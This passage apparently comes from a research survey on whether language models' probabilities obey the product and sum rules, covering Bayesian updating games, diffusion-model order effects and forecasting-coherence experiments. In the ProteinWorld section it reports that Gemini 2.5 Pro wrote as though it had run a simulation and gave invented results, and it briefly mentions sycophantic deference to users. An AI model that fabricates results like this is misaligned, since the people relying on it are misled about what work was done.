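Researchers have tested the second case, where evidence arrives in the prompt, in several ways. They have looked for exchangeability, which means that reordering a set of observations leaves their joint probability unchanged. They have also looked for the martingale property, which means that a present credence equals the weighted average of the possible later ones. A system violates this property if its present credence in a late train is 0.45 but it plans to move to 0.5 after snow and 0.3 after no snow, for a weighted average of 0.4. The gap of 0.05 is also the sure loss in the table. The martingale test can miss violations of conditionalization, however, such as plans of 0.5 and 0.4, which average 0.45.

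*From Prompts to Posteriors*, by Linus Filbry, Luckeciano Melo and Yarin Gal, summarises the earlier results. Networks trained specifically to approximate Bayesian inference from examples in a prompt can do so. General-purpose language models do worse. In 2024, Falck and colleagues used the martingale approach and found that these models violate exchangeability, while Kossen and colleagues found that the weight the models give a piece of evidence depends on its position in the prompt. In 2026, Chlon and colleagues described the models as Bayesian only on average over different orderings.

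In experiments that appeared in October 2026, Filbry, Melo and Gal first checked whether models' stated probabilities are coherent enough for updating to make sense. They used questions about future events from the forecasting benchmark ForecastBench to make ten scenarios of each of three kinds: an event and its denial, a series of six events in which each includes the next, and one event worded in two ways. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B, none of which was among the strongest models by then.

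When the questions were asked in separate chats, violation rates were above 50 percent for almost every combination of model and rule. Gemini gave a 35 percent chance of a Chinese blockade or quarantine of Taiwan by September 2026 and an 88 percent chance of neither. It gave Russia a 60 percent chance of controlling at least 70 percent of the Donbass at the end of October, but an 80 percent chance of controlling at least 75 percent. When the questions were asked in sequence in a single chat, violations fell to 10 percent for Gemini and to one scenario in thirty for Gemma.

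The rates for separate chats probably overstate the problem. The test counted any deviation, however small, and random sampling can slightly change a model's answers even to identical questions. A few pairs were also imperfect. One treated Elon Musk's removal as head of Tesla and his still holding the job in 2027 as exact opposites, but he could resign. Another treated a court blocking a rule and striking it down as the same event, but a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. Neither flaw explains a total of 123 percent for Taiwan.

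The improvement within one chat is harder to interpret. Filbry and colleagues suggest that models can apply the elementary rules but have no set of beliefs that lasts from one conversation to the next. When its earlier answer of 0.35 is in the chat, a model only has to subtract it from 1, so a coherent second answer is little evidence that the first was a settled opinion.

### Animals and invented proteins

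The updating experiments used two games. In the first, 20 Questions, a model tries to identify one of 40 animals by asking up to twenty yes-or-no questions. Filbry and colleagues asked the model how well each animal fitted all the answers so far. They also asked it how likely each answer would be for each animal and multiplied those probabilities, starting from equal credences. If the model updates by Bayes' rule, the two methods should agree.

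This tests a model against its own numbers, which is close to what the coherence arguments require. But multiplying the probabilities assumes that the answers are independent once the animal is fixed. Suppose a model is asked about a capybara and assigns a probability of 0.5 to "yes" for both "Does it live in water?" and "Is it aquatic?". The product is 0.25, but the questions mean almost the same thing, so a sensible reasoner would put the chance of two "yes" answers near 0.5. Some of the measured disagreement could come from this assumption.

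The second game, ProteinWorld, avoids this ambiguity because its prompt describes eight invented proteins, gives each a starting probability, and states how the results of six possible experiments depend on the protein. The correct credences after any set of results can therefore be calculated. Filbry and colleagues measured errors by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average extra logarithmic penalty for using the model's credences instead of the correct ones. They also compared the model's final credence in the true protein with that of an ideal Bayesian that chose its own experiments.

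Five open models did badly on both games when they had to answer without writing out their reasoning. Their errors became large after a few observations, and their credence in the true answer ended up more than 30 percentage points below the ideal reasoner's. In a small example with four equally likely proteins, one measurement had a probability density of 0.354 under the first protein, 0.012 under the second, and practically zero under the others. The correct credence in the first protein is therefore 0.354/0.366 = 0.967. Gemma 4 31B gave it 0.643 without reasoning, a divergence of about 0.32 nats, and exactly 0.967 with reasoning.

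Reasoning had a similar effect more widely. In the simple version of ProteinWorld, the three models that had a reasoning mode came close to the correct credences however many experiments they had seen. Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal reasoner there, and in 20 Questions it stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The remaining errors in ProteinWorld were arithmetic mistakes or answers cut off by the length limit, and the models often rechecked a correct result for thousands of tokens.

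A harder version of ProteinWorld has no exact formula for the correct credences, so they have to be estimated by simulation. The table gives Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers to one such problem.

| Protein | Correct | Reasoning and running code | Reasoning only | Reasoning, with simulation forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.372 | 0.102 | 0.546 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.266 | 0.847 | 0.000 |
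| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.214 | 0.008 | 0.454 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.148 | 0.043 | 0.000 |

With reasoning alone, the model identified simulation as the right method, but it wrote as though it had run one and reported invented results. When told not to simulate, it used rough approximations and gave zero credence to two proteins whose correct combined credence was 0.42. Under Bayes' rule, no later evidence could raise those credences, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. Once it could run Python code, the model wrote a working simulation and came within 0.014 of every correct value. Across all the hard problems, running code brought both the divergence and the gap to the ideal reasoner close to zero.

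ProteinWorld shows that a model can calculate by conditionalization when the prompt supplies every number, but not that the model's own opinions change in the same way. A model could solve every protein problem and still give a claim a probability of 0.6 supposing that it snows and 0.5 after learning that it has snowed, because nobody has given it a starting probability for snow or asked it to calculate.

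The results also bear on how developers build systems that gather evidence. BED-LLM, a method that Choudhury and colleagues published in 2026, asks a model only how likely an answer is under a single hypothesis, and does the rest of the updating in ordinary code. On 20 Questions, Filbry and colleagues found that the simpler approach of telling a reasoning model to do the whole procedure itself identified the animals about as well. They still recommend keeping an explicit record of the system's current credences, so that it can start the next conversation from the same numbers and people can inspect them.

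## Whether the product rule holds among a model's token probabilities

The credences in those experiments were numbers that models wrote out. A model's next-token probabilities are different numbers, and in the usual kind of language model they can't violate the product rule.

Suppose a language model that works from left to right gives "night" a probability of 0.5 as the next word after some opening words, and then gives "train" a probability of 0.6 after "night" (treating each word as one token). Its probability for "night train" is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, because the probability of a string is defined as the product of its next-token probabilities. This is the chain rule, which applies the product rule once for each token. The model has no separate number for the pair that could disagree with the product. Textbooks instead start with joint probabilities and define conditional ones from them.

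Young, Chen and You (2023), in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*, point out that the product rule holds for a left-to-right model however it was trained, and even if it was never trained. They argue by counting. With two words and two positions, there are four possible strings, whose probabilities must add up to 1, so three numbers fix the whole distribution. A left-to-right model supplies exactly three: one for the first word, and one for the second word after each possible first word. Any three numbers between 0 and 1 give a valid distribution. The only exception is that a network could reserve some probability for text that never ends, but Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, note that common models meet conditions that rule this out.

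A network with random weights produces gibberish, but the probabilities it assigns to strings are therefore as coherent as those of the best model available. Establishing this coherence does not require Cox's theorem or a Dutch-book argument, and the coherence is not evidence of good judgement.

### Filling blanks in either order

The product rule is no longer guaranteed to hold when a network learns its conditional probabilities separately. Masked language models learn to fill in blanks from the words on both sides. Diffusion language models write by filling in a row of blanks, potentially in any order. Both kinds of network assign a probability to each word in each blank, given whatever is already visible, but nothing in their design makes these probabilities consistent with one another.

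Suppose a sentence has two blanks. If the network fills the first blank first, it gives "night" 0.5 there and then "train" 0.6 in the second, so "night train" gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. If it starts with the second blank, it gives "train" 0.4 there and then "night" 0.9 in the first, so the phrase gets 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. No single distribution could produce all four numbers. If they were prices, a bettor could use the first pair to buy a $1 bet on "night train" for 30 cents and the second pair to sell it for 36 cents, gaining six cents whichever words belong in the blanks.

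With two words and two blanks, such a network supplies six free numbers. Three would fix the distribution, so the other three can conflict with them. Kim (2026), in *Path-Dependent Denoising*, measures the conflict by the log ratio of the two products, here ln(0.30/0.36) = −0.18. Kim proves that the gap between any two orders is a sum of such terms, one for each swap of neighbours needed to turn one order into the other. The gap would be zero if the network had learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. People's habit of writing from left to right doesn't by itself create a gap, because a true distribution over texts can be factored in any order.

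A diffusion model can still generate text from a coherent distribution. According to *DUEL* (2026), the same trained network yields a different distribution for each rule that chooses which blanks to fill next. Anyone who keeps to one rule samples from one distribution. The incoherence appears when someone treats the network's separate predictions as parts of a single distribution that doesn't depend on the rule.

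### One network, many orders

Yao (2026), in *Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models*, measured this effect in the diffusion model LLaDA-2.1-mini. Yao took 1,000 passages of web text, gave the model the first 32 tokens of each, and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the 128 tokens that followed. Only the order of prediction varied. If the model's probabilities came from one joint distribution, their product for each passage would be the same in every order.

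Instead, the average log-probability per token ranged from −3.00 nats, for left to right, to −3.49 nats. These averages correspond to probabilities of about 0.05 and 0.03 per token. Over 128 tokens, the probabilities of the whole sequence differ by a factor of about 10^27.

The lowest figure came from an order that always predicted the least probable of the remaining correct tokens next. That order requires knowing the passage in advance, so nobody could use it to write new text, and 0.49 nats probably overstates the gap between orders that people would use. The order is still a fair test of coherence, because the product rule applies to every order. Using the passage to choose the order doesn't by itself lower the score. When Yao used it to pick the most probable correct token first, the score was nearly the same as for left to right.

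LLaDA-2.1-mini works through text in blocks of 32 tokens, so Yao could change the order only within a block, which made the test lenient in this respect. Yao also tested only one model at one size.

When the network wrote its own text by filling in the token it was most confident about at each step, it still went almost from left to right. Random orders did much worse. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, accuracy was 55 percent from left to right and 20 percent in random order. The network always took the most probable token, which can produce different text in different orders even when the probabilities are coherent, so the drop isn't in itself evidence of incoherence. Suppose "night train" has probability 0.30, "night bus" 0.25, "day bus" 0.35 and "day train" 0.10. Choosing the more probable word at each step produces "night train" from left to right and "day bus"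 from right to left.

### Separate networks for separate orders

A left-to-right model also implies a probability for "night" given that the next word is "train", but calculating it means trying every possible first word, which is impractical for long passages. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, therefore trained a separate network for each order.

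They first proved that a sequence's perplexity should be the same whatever order its tokens are predicted in. Each conditional probability is the probability of the tokens so far, including the new one, divided by the probability of the tokens before it. Multiplying these ratios together cancels everything except the probability of the whole sequence, which is the same for every order. Perplexity is e raised to the power of minus the average log-probability per token, so it must be the same too.

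Luo and colleagues trained 27 versions of GPT-2, an older language model, on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers. They used three sizes, three orders (forward, backward and one fixed scrambling of the positions) and three random starting points. Every sequence began with a marker, so that the networks also had to predict the first real token. Without the marker, a forward network would give "night train" only the probability of "train" after "night" (say, 0.6), and a backward network would give it only the probability of "night" before "train" (say, 0.9). These two probabilities needn't be equal. Several earlier comparisons had made the mistake of leaving out the first token's probability.

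On 9,413 held-out sequences, forward and backward perplexities had a correlation of 0.995, but the forward networks did slightly better at every size. The table gives the average difference in perplexity divided by the standard deviation of the differences, so it shows how consistent the gap is, not how large.

| Parameters | Forward and backward | Forward, different starting points | Forward and scrambled |
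|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 0.19 | 0.31 | 2.38 |
| 355 million | 0.42 | 0.04 | 2.06 |
| 774 million | 0.67 | 0.14 | 2.15 |

Reversing the token order mattered no more than changing the random starting point for the smallest networks, but clearly mattered more for the larger ones. Scrambling the order mattered far more at every size. Luo and colleagues trace the differences to attention, the mechanism networks use to draw on earlier tokens. The forward and backward networks gave more weight to the nearest and most distant tokens, while the scrambled ones followed a different pattern.

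None of the 27 networks violates the product rule, because each predicts in one fixed order and is therefore coherent by construction. The distributions differ between networks, so at most one of the orders led to the true distribution. Yao's result is the stronger evidence of incoherence because it comes from a single set of weights.

### Earlier results on masked models

Researchers had already found such conflicts in masked language models. Young and colleagues took groups of four phrases, such as "brown cats", "brown dogs", "white cats" and "white dogs", for which any seven of eight conditional probabilities determine the eighth. In two versions of the model RoBERTa, the eighth probability the model gave typically differed from the calculated one by a factor of more than two. *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models* (2023) reports that adjusting such probabilities to be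 nearly compatible sometimes improved the predictions, as the accuracy argument might suggest.

Wagner, Slavutsky and Abend (2024), in *CONTESTS*, compared the two orders of filling in a pair of neighbouring words. Sixteen of 18 models showed a statistically significant bias towards one order on recent news articles, and all 18 did on Wikipedia text. But 11 of the models generate text one token after another, so the experimenters had to prompt them for the missing word.

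Two of the three researchers, Wagner and Abend, later rejected that part of the test, arguing that continuing a text and answering a question about it call for different probabilities. If "train" follows "the night" in 60 percent of texts, a model that continues the text should give it 0.6, but a model that has to name the most likely next word should answer "train" every time, with a probability near 1. Their objection doesn't affect the results for the seven masked models, all of which failed on both kinds of text.

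### Many strings for one proposition

People make the same mistake when they treat the probability of a string as a credence in what it means. Different wordings of one answer, such as "late" and "delayed", divide its probability between them. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) describe this problem in *Surface Form Competition*.

A network whose probabilities over strings are coherent can still give a conjunction a higher probability than one of its parts. For example, it could give the complete sentence "They ate fish and chips." a higher probability than "They ate fish." This violates no rule of probability, because the two sentences are different strings, but nobody should find it more credible that people ate fish and chips than that they ate fish.

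One could try to add up the probabilities of all the strings that express a proposition. Wagner and Abend doubt that this works in general, because it isn't clear where to count an answer such as "probably heads", and a longer text describes many events at once. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, propose asking a yes-or-no question and adding up the different ways to agree and to disagree:

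credence = P(agree) / (P(agree) + P(disagree))

If "yes" has probability 0.45, other forms of agreement 0.09, forms of disagreement 0.36 and evasive answers the remaining 0.10, the credence is 0.54/0.90 = 0.6. Counting every form of agreement avoids the objection in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) that there is no reason to favor the word "yes" over other words that mean the same.

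But the formula needs a new prompt for each proposition. To get credences in snow, in a late train if it snows, and in both, someone must ask three questions, and the chain rule doesn't relate the answers to different questions. The three credences could be 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, as in the running example, even though the model's probabilities for strings are coherent.

### Sentences with "if"

The chain rule does apply to the string "If it snows, the train will be late". The probability of the whole string equals the probability of "If it snows," times the probability of the rest given those words. But neither factor is a credence about the weather or the trains. The second, for example, may be high just because people who mention snow and trains together are usually warning about delays.

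A deeper obstacle to identifying P(A|B) with the probability of a sentence is that no ordinary proposition "if B then A" can have the probability P(A|B) under every probability distribution. David Lewis showed this in 1976, and *Deterministic Bayesian Logic* states the result formally. Suppose X were such a proposition for "if it snows, the train is late". Given that the train is late, X would have probability 1, since the train would be late given snow as well. Given that the train is on time, X would have probability 0. The law of total probability averages over these two cases, so X would be exactly as probable as a late train. But a late train can have probability 0.6 given snow and 0.45 overall, as in an earlier example, and X would need to have both probabilities.

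Some logicians avoid this result by interpreting "if" sentences differently. *Certain and Uncertain Inference with Indicative Conditionals* (2022) follows de Finetti in treating an "if" sentence as void when its condition is false. The law of total probability then fails for such sentences, which blocks the proof. *Probabilities of conditionals and previsions of iterated conditionals* (Sanfilippo, Gilio and colleagues, 2019) instead rejects the principle that "if C, then if B then A" is equivalent to "if B and C, then A". Either approach can give an "if" sentence the right probability of being correct, but this is different from the probability that a network will write the sentence.

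### Writing a sentence and believing it

People don't mention facts in proportion to how often they are true. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models are biased towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers rarely mention that a banana is yellow. A language model that predicted such text perfectly would have the wrong probabilities for the colour of bananas.

Training a model to give good answers creates a different mismatch. *RankAlign* (2025) measures how closely a model's probability of producing an answer correlates with its probability of saying "yes" when asked whether that answer is correct. But *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) points out that the two probabilities should sometimes differ. A model should prefer "heart attack" to rarer names for the same condition when writing an answer, but accept all of them when judging one.

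Rewarding correct answers can make even a coherent forecaster's token probabilities violate the product rule. Suppose a forecaster has credences of 0.6 in snow, 0.6 in a late train given snow, and so 0.36 in both. If it must answer yes or no about each, it gets the most correct answers on average by always answering "yes" to the first two questions and "no" to the third. Its probabilities of writing "yes" are then 1, 1 and 0, but the product rule requires the third to be 1.

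Wagner and Abend conclude that people who want a model's probability for an event should ask the model to state it. This removes the forecaster's reason to exaggerate, since the accurate answer is now a number such as "0.6". The chain rule then applies to the model's probabilities of writing each number, but it doesn't make the numbers consistent with one another.

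## What experiments find in the probabilities that models state

A direct test of the product rule takes three questions, for example how likely it is to snow, how likely a train is to be late if it snows, and how likely it is that both happen. Paleka and colleagues put sets of questions like this to language models in 2024. Newer models have since replaced those models, and most experiments on the newer ones include no conditional questions. These experiments test the sum rule, or a consequence of the sum and product rules together.

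### A direct test on older models

Paleka and colleagues collected questions about future events from the sites Metaculus and Manifold, and generated more from news articles. A language model combined related questions into sets, and a second pass removed sets whose questions weren't logically related as intended. The forecasters, built on models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-mini, then answered every question separately. Most answered 500 sets for each of ten rules.

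A set failed if some coherent answers were certain to beat the model's answers by at least 0.01 under the logarithmic score. Someone who gives 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its denial would narrowly fail. So would the system in the running example, whose credences of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 can be improved by 0.011. The table shows how often o1-mini failed.

| Rule | Forecasting sites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
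| Product rule | 41% | 66% |
| Product rule for three events | 30% | 54% |
| Law of total probability | 47% | 45% |
| An event and its denial add up to 1 | 58% | 52% |
| Same event, different wording | 56% | 53% |

Under this score, breaking the product rule (first row) is equivalent to giving two different credences to "snow and a late train". Since o1-mini gave clearly different credences to reworded questions more than half the time (last row), its failures on the product rule may have little to do with conditional questions. The news questions were the only ones on which it broke the product rule more often than it gave clearly different credences to paraphrases.

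Forecasters that violated the product rule more severely tended to be less accurate. The size of their violations correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on questions from the forecasting sites and 0.71 on news questions. For violations of the rule on an event and its denial, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. One reason may be that the product rule is harder to satisfy by accident. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that always answers 50 percent passes the checks on denials, paraphrases and total probability. It fails the product rule, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25. However, the correlations come from only a small group of forecasters, and better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

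Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models for probabilities involving 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. The questions combined events using "and", "or" and "not", but didn't ask for conditional probabilities. The sum rule requires the credence in A plus the credence in "B but not A" to equal the credence in "A or B". The models' answers deviated from equations like this one in the same pattern as people's do. The larger models deviated less, but no model's answers were coherent.

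Zhu and Griffiths favour the explanation that each answer is a coherent probability pulled towards the middle of the scale. Suppose every answer moves a fifth of the way to 0.5. Probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.34 and 0.26, which add up to 0.60, but their true total of 0.5 is unchanged. The pull also changes the coherent snow credences 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.5, 0.58 and 0.34, which violate the product rule because 0.5 × 0.58 is 0.29, not 0.34. A bettor could exploit these answers, although a single rescaling would correct them all.

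### Consequences of the product rule

Bayes' rule comes from using the product rule twice. The credence in "A and B" must equal both P(A|B) × P(B) and P(B|A) × P(A), so a researcher can compare the two products without asking the model about "A and B" itself.

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, ran a test of this kind on two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the scenario, a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The model estimated the probability that the man was the doctor, and again after reading that one of the two had recently performed surgery. It also estimated what share of doctors and what share of nurses perform surgery. Each of the 840 conversations included all these estimates.

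The models came close to Bayes' rule, as people do on this task, but the test was easy. In at least 99 percent of trials, they said that the share of nurses who perform surgery is zero, and Bayes' rule then makes it certain that the doctor operated, whatever the first estimate was. The order of the questions still mattered. When Claude gave the shares first, it was certain of the doctor in all 210 conversations. When it gave them last, its median answer was 95 percent, which contradicts the share of zero it usually then gave for nurses.

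*BASIL* (2025) uses the same comparison to study sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran et al., 2025) reports that larger and more capable models update more consistently with Bayes' rule.

Under the product rule, it is also always a mistake to rate a conjunction as more probable than one of its parts, because the conditional credence would have to exceed 1. Testing a model for this mistake doesn't require asking it a conditional question.

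Recent models rarely make this mistake on standard questions. On the 50 English items of *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never made it, while Claude Haiku 4.5 made it 5 percent of the time and Mistral Large 10 percent. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) found that GPT-5's credences in an event and its denial almost always added up to 1, but that the model sometimes gave a conjunction too high a probability.

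Success on familiar questions may not show that a model has learned the rules of probability, though. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) reports a test of Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text, on a well-known puzzle from psychology. Jev had to say whether it is more probable that a person has a certain occupation or that the person has that occupation and also belongs to an activist group. It chose correctly in all 500 answers to the original version and incorrectly in all 500 answers to an edited one. It seems to have learned the answer to the puzzle without learning the rule behind it. Jev only had to compare the two statements, so the test doesn't show what credence it would have given each one.

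### Fourteen questions about a stock

Andrews and Sarkar ran the largest of these experiments, which collected 365,100 answers. They chose 50 trading dates in late 2025 and two stocks for each date, which gave 100 stock-days. The prompt listed the stock's previous 60 daily returns without naming the company. The model had to forecast the next day's return, measured in standard deviations and divided into four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and at least 1. These ranges can be combined into fourteen events that are neither impossible nor certain, such as "below −1 or at least 1". They asked for the probability of each event in a separate session.

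The measure of incoherence is the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per unit staked, which equals the largest change any answer needs to reach the closest coherent set. Across the fifteen models, the average over stock-days ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B's answers are almost coherent, but rounding to four decimal places doesn't explain the remaining incoherence, since it could account for a profit of only 0.00005. Making Mistral Small 3.2's answers coherent typically requires changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points. The models tested also included several from the leading laboratories, such as Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

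These differences are much larger than the differences in accuracy. The models' Brier scores lay between 0.197 and 0.216. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in coherence but only 32 in accuracy. The two rankings were nevertheless similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The accuracy argument predicts a small part of this correlation. Replacing Mistral's answers with the closest coherent ones would lower its average Brier score by at least 0.003, whatever the stocks did. That is much less than the 0.019 gap between the best and worst models, so most of the correlation must come from something else, such as general ability.

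Stated probabilities were more incoherent when the events had more connections. In one variation, Andrews and Sarkar described two stocks, A and B, and asked about the ranges of each stock alone and about all sixteen combinations of those ranges. Adding the combinations raised the guaranteed profit from betting against GPT-OSS-120B by 0.0024. Some increase was unavoidable, because more questions can only add chances to bet, so they also compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how closely the events were related. The profit was about 0.001 higher for sets that included every term of a sum, such as the four combinations in which stock A falls sharply, than for sets that left every sum incomplete.

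Andrews and Sarkar tested the sum rule, including its requirement that the probabilities of the joint events add up to the probability of the single one. They didn't test the product rule for stated conditional credences. They asked how likely stock A was to fall sharply and how likely A and B were to both fall sharply, but not how likely B was to fall sharply if A did. A model could answer that last question with any number and still have a guaranteed profit of zero.

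### Irrelevant remarks and questions asked together

GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the fifteen models in the standard set-up, but small changes to the prompt could increase its incoherence tenfold. Naming the company made the answers less coherent, as did adding a news headline about it. Stating how often past returns had fallen in each range made the answers more coherent, but telling the model to count the returns itself made them much less coherent. A model that counts sixty numbers afresh in each session may get different totals, whereas the stated counts stay the same.

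Andrews and Sarkar also added remarks from the person asking. Incoherence rose when the person mentioned having had coffee that morning or having a phone battery at 70 percent. It rose most when the person expressed optimism or reported a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 percent.

The last of these, the user's gut feeling, is a poor example of an irrelevant remark. Each question went to a separate session, so the user claimed a gut feeling of 70 percent about a sharp fall in one session and about no sharp fall in another. If a model would otherwise give two opposite events 0.4 and 0.6, but moves each answer a tenth of the way towards 0.7 in deference to the user, it states 0.43 and 0.61, which add up to 1.04. Each answer might be sensible given what that user said, but the two answers rest on different information. The remarks about the coffee and the phone battery are better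 evidence of a fault, because they are unrelated to the stock and were the same in every session.

Asking all fourteen questions in one prompt instead reduced the guaranteed profit nearly to zero, leaving about as much as rounding would produce. Pairing each event with its complement also reduced the profit, while pairing more loosely related events increased it.

This result fits the distinction between competence and performance that Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) borrow from cognitive science in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. A model may fail under one phrasing because of the test conditions (performance), not because it lacks the ability (competence). When GPT-OSS-120B sees all fourteen questions together, it can choose four probabilities and add them up, so it clearly has the ability to apply the sum rule. But people who ask it one question at a time don't benefit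 from that ability.

Random variation explains little of the incoherence in separate sessions. When Andrews and Sarkar gave GPT-OSS-120B the same prompt five times, 95 percent of its answers were identical all five times, and averaging the five reduced the incoherence only modestly.

### Averaging over a hidden cause

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked current models conditional questions to test whether their credences follow the law of total probability. For example, if a model gives snow a credence of 0.5, and a late train 0.6 with snow and 0.3 without it, the law requires a credence of 0.45 for a late train overall. Potash wanted to know whether ordinary models already have the consistency that LawZero's Scientist AI would be trained to have.

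In one of Potash's items, a model reads reports from three sources on whether a textile plant will close, along with each source's past record. Each source is either careful or careless, and the model has to infer which. In separate calls, the model gives the probability that the plant will close, the probability that one source, the Vigoum Gazette, is careful, and the probability of closure if the Gazette is careful and if it is careless. The correct answers are 0.307 for closure, 0.258 for a careful Gazette, 0.114 for closure if the Gazette is careful, and 0.374 for closure if it is careless. The average of the last two, weighted by 0.258 and 0.742, is 0.307, which matches the probability of closure.

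The conditional questions begin "Suppose you additionally learn, from a completely reliable check, the following". An ordinary assertion in a prompt is hard to interpret because the writer may not be trustworthy, and this wording removes that doubt. Potash used only this wording for the condition, so the results may not carry over to a plain "if".

Potash measured the gap between the direct answer and the weighted average in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p). Near a probability of 0.5, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points, and a gap of 0.37 is the difference between 0.50 and 0.59. To separate unstable answers from inconsistent ones, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings. If the gap is 0.3 in one wording and −0.3 in another, the model is merely unstable and averaging several answers would help, but asking again won't remove a gap that is 0.3 in every wording.

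| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap (95% interval) | Wording noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 0.64 |

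The persistent gap is a root-mean-square, so a few large gaps can push it above the average. This is clearest for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which had a median gap of only 0.013 but was consistently far off on a few items. GLM and Gemini had the same average gap, but GLM's came mostly from changes of wording, while much of Gemini's remained in every wording. The intervals are wide because there are only 83 cases per model.

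The two most coherent models were within about two percentage points on average. They wrote the least reasoning, 400 to 500 tokens per answer, compared with 4,400 to 16,900 for Gemini, GLM, Grok and DeepSeek. Potash compared different wordings of the same question and found no sign that longer reasoning made a model more or less coherent.

The kind of item mattered more. The models were nearly perfect when the prompt, whether about the sources or a machine fault, stated every probability. They did worse when it used phrases such as "usually" or "most sources are careful", and worst when the claim combined several smaller claims. On verbal items with these combined claims, the average gap was 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. In log-odds, a gap of 0.80 is the difference between probabilities of 0.50 and 0.69.

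### Which rule did the models break?

The law of total probability depends on both the product rule and the sum rule. Suppose a model gives the numbers above for snow and for a late train given snow and given no snow, but puts a late train at 0.55 overall when the law requires 0.45. The model violates the product rule if its credence in "snow and a late train" isn't 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, and it violates the sum rule if its credences in "snow and a late train" and "no snow and a late train" don't add up to 0.55. Potash didn't ask for those joint credences, so a gap can't be attributed to the product rule alone.

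Some of Potash's items are an exception because the condition is part of the claim. For example, the claim may be "the publisher in the Halvard Building publishes an author who writes about the Cold War", and the condition may be that this publisher publishes that author. The claim is false whenever the condition is false, so one of the two terms in the weighted average should be zero, and the law reduces to the product rule. In one such item, the condition has probability 0.487 and the claim has probability 0.939 given the condition, so the claim should have a probability of about 0.46.

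This is very close to a direct test of the product rule on current models, but Potash's averages combine these cases with others in which the condition is the reliability of a source. The large figures for verbal claims, up to 0.80 for Haiku, are combined averages of this kind. They make it likely that some current models break the product rule, but they don't show how often. Haiku tended to rate the whole claim higher than its ratings of the parts implied, while Gemini tended to rate it lower. Potash has released the questions and the code, so another researcher could test these cases separately.

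A few of Potash's items test the difference between conditioning and intervening. In these items, a laboratory charged batteries slowly or fast, and the older batches mostly got one treatment. The models had to say how likely a battery was to keep its capacity if the laboratory charged it slowly regardless of its batch. DeepSeek answered 0.6735 for one item, which is exactly the success rate among the batteries that the laboratory had charged slowly. DeepSeek's own answers to the other questions implied the correct answer, 0.605. GLM made the same kind of error on the same item. Otherwise, the models' answers to these questions were almost perfectly consistent.

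*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates conditional credences with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a network's internal activity. One method reads a conditional credence directly, and another calculates it from a joint credence, using a probe trained on statements of the form "x and P". Comparing the two results is similar in form to testing the product rule. But the comparison applies to what the probes extract from the network, and the model might state different numbers when asked.

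### Reading a probability from the same model in two ways

Most of these experiments had the models write out their probabilities. Li, He and Li (2026) show in *Beyond Calibration* how much this choice can matter. They took 160 items, each with exactly one correct label out of three, and asked the open model Qwen3.8-27B whether a given label applied and whether it did not. They obtained the model's probabilities in two ways, by reading the probability of "yes" as its first token and by having it write its probabilities for "yes" and "no".

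The model's credences in a statement and its negation should sum to 1. The sum was off by 0.293 on average when the credences were read from the first token, but by only 0.122 when the model wrote them out. The first-token sums were too low, and in 196 of 480 pairs the model rejected both the statement and its negation. The written sums were slightly too high. The same model can therefore appear biased against answering yes or toward it on the same questions, depending on how its credences are measured.

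Li and colleagues ran the same test on Jev, whose answers were off by 0.064 on average, about five times what random variation between identical requests would produce. When they asked Jev about all three labels separately, the credences added up to 1.14 on average instead of 1. Both results violate the sum rule, as in the experiment on stocks.

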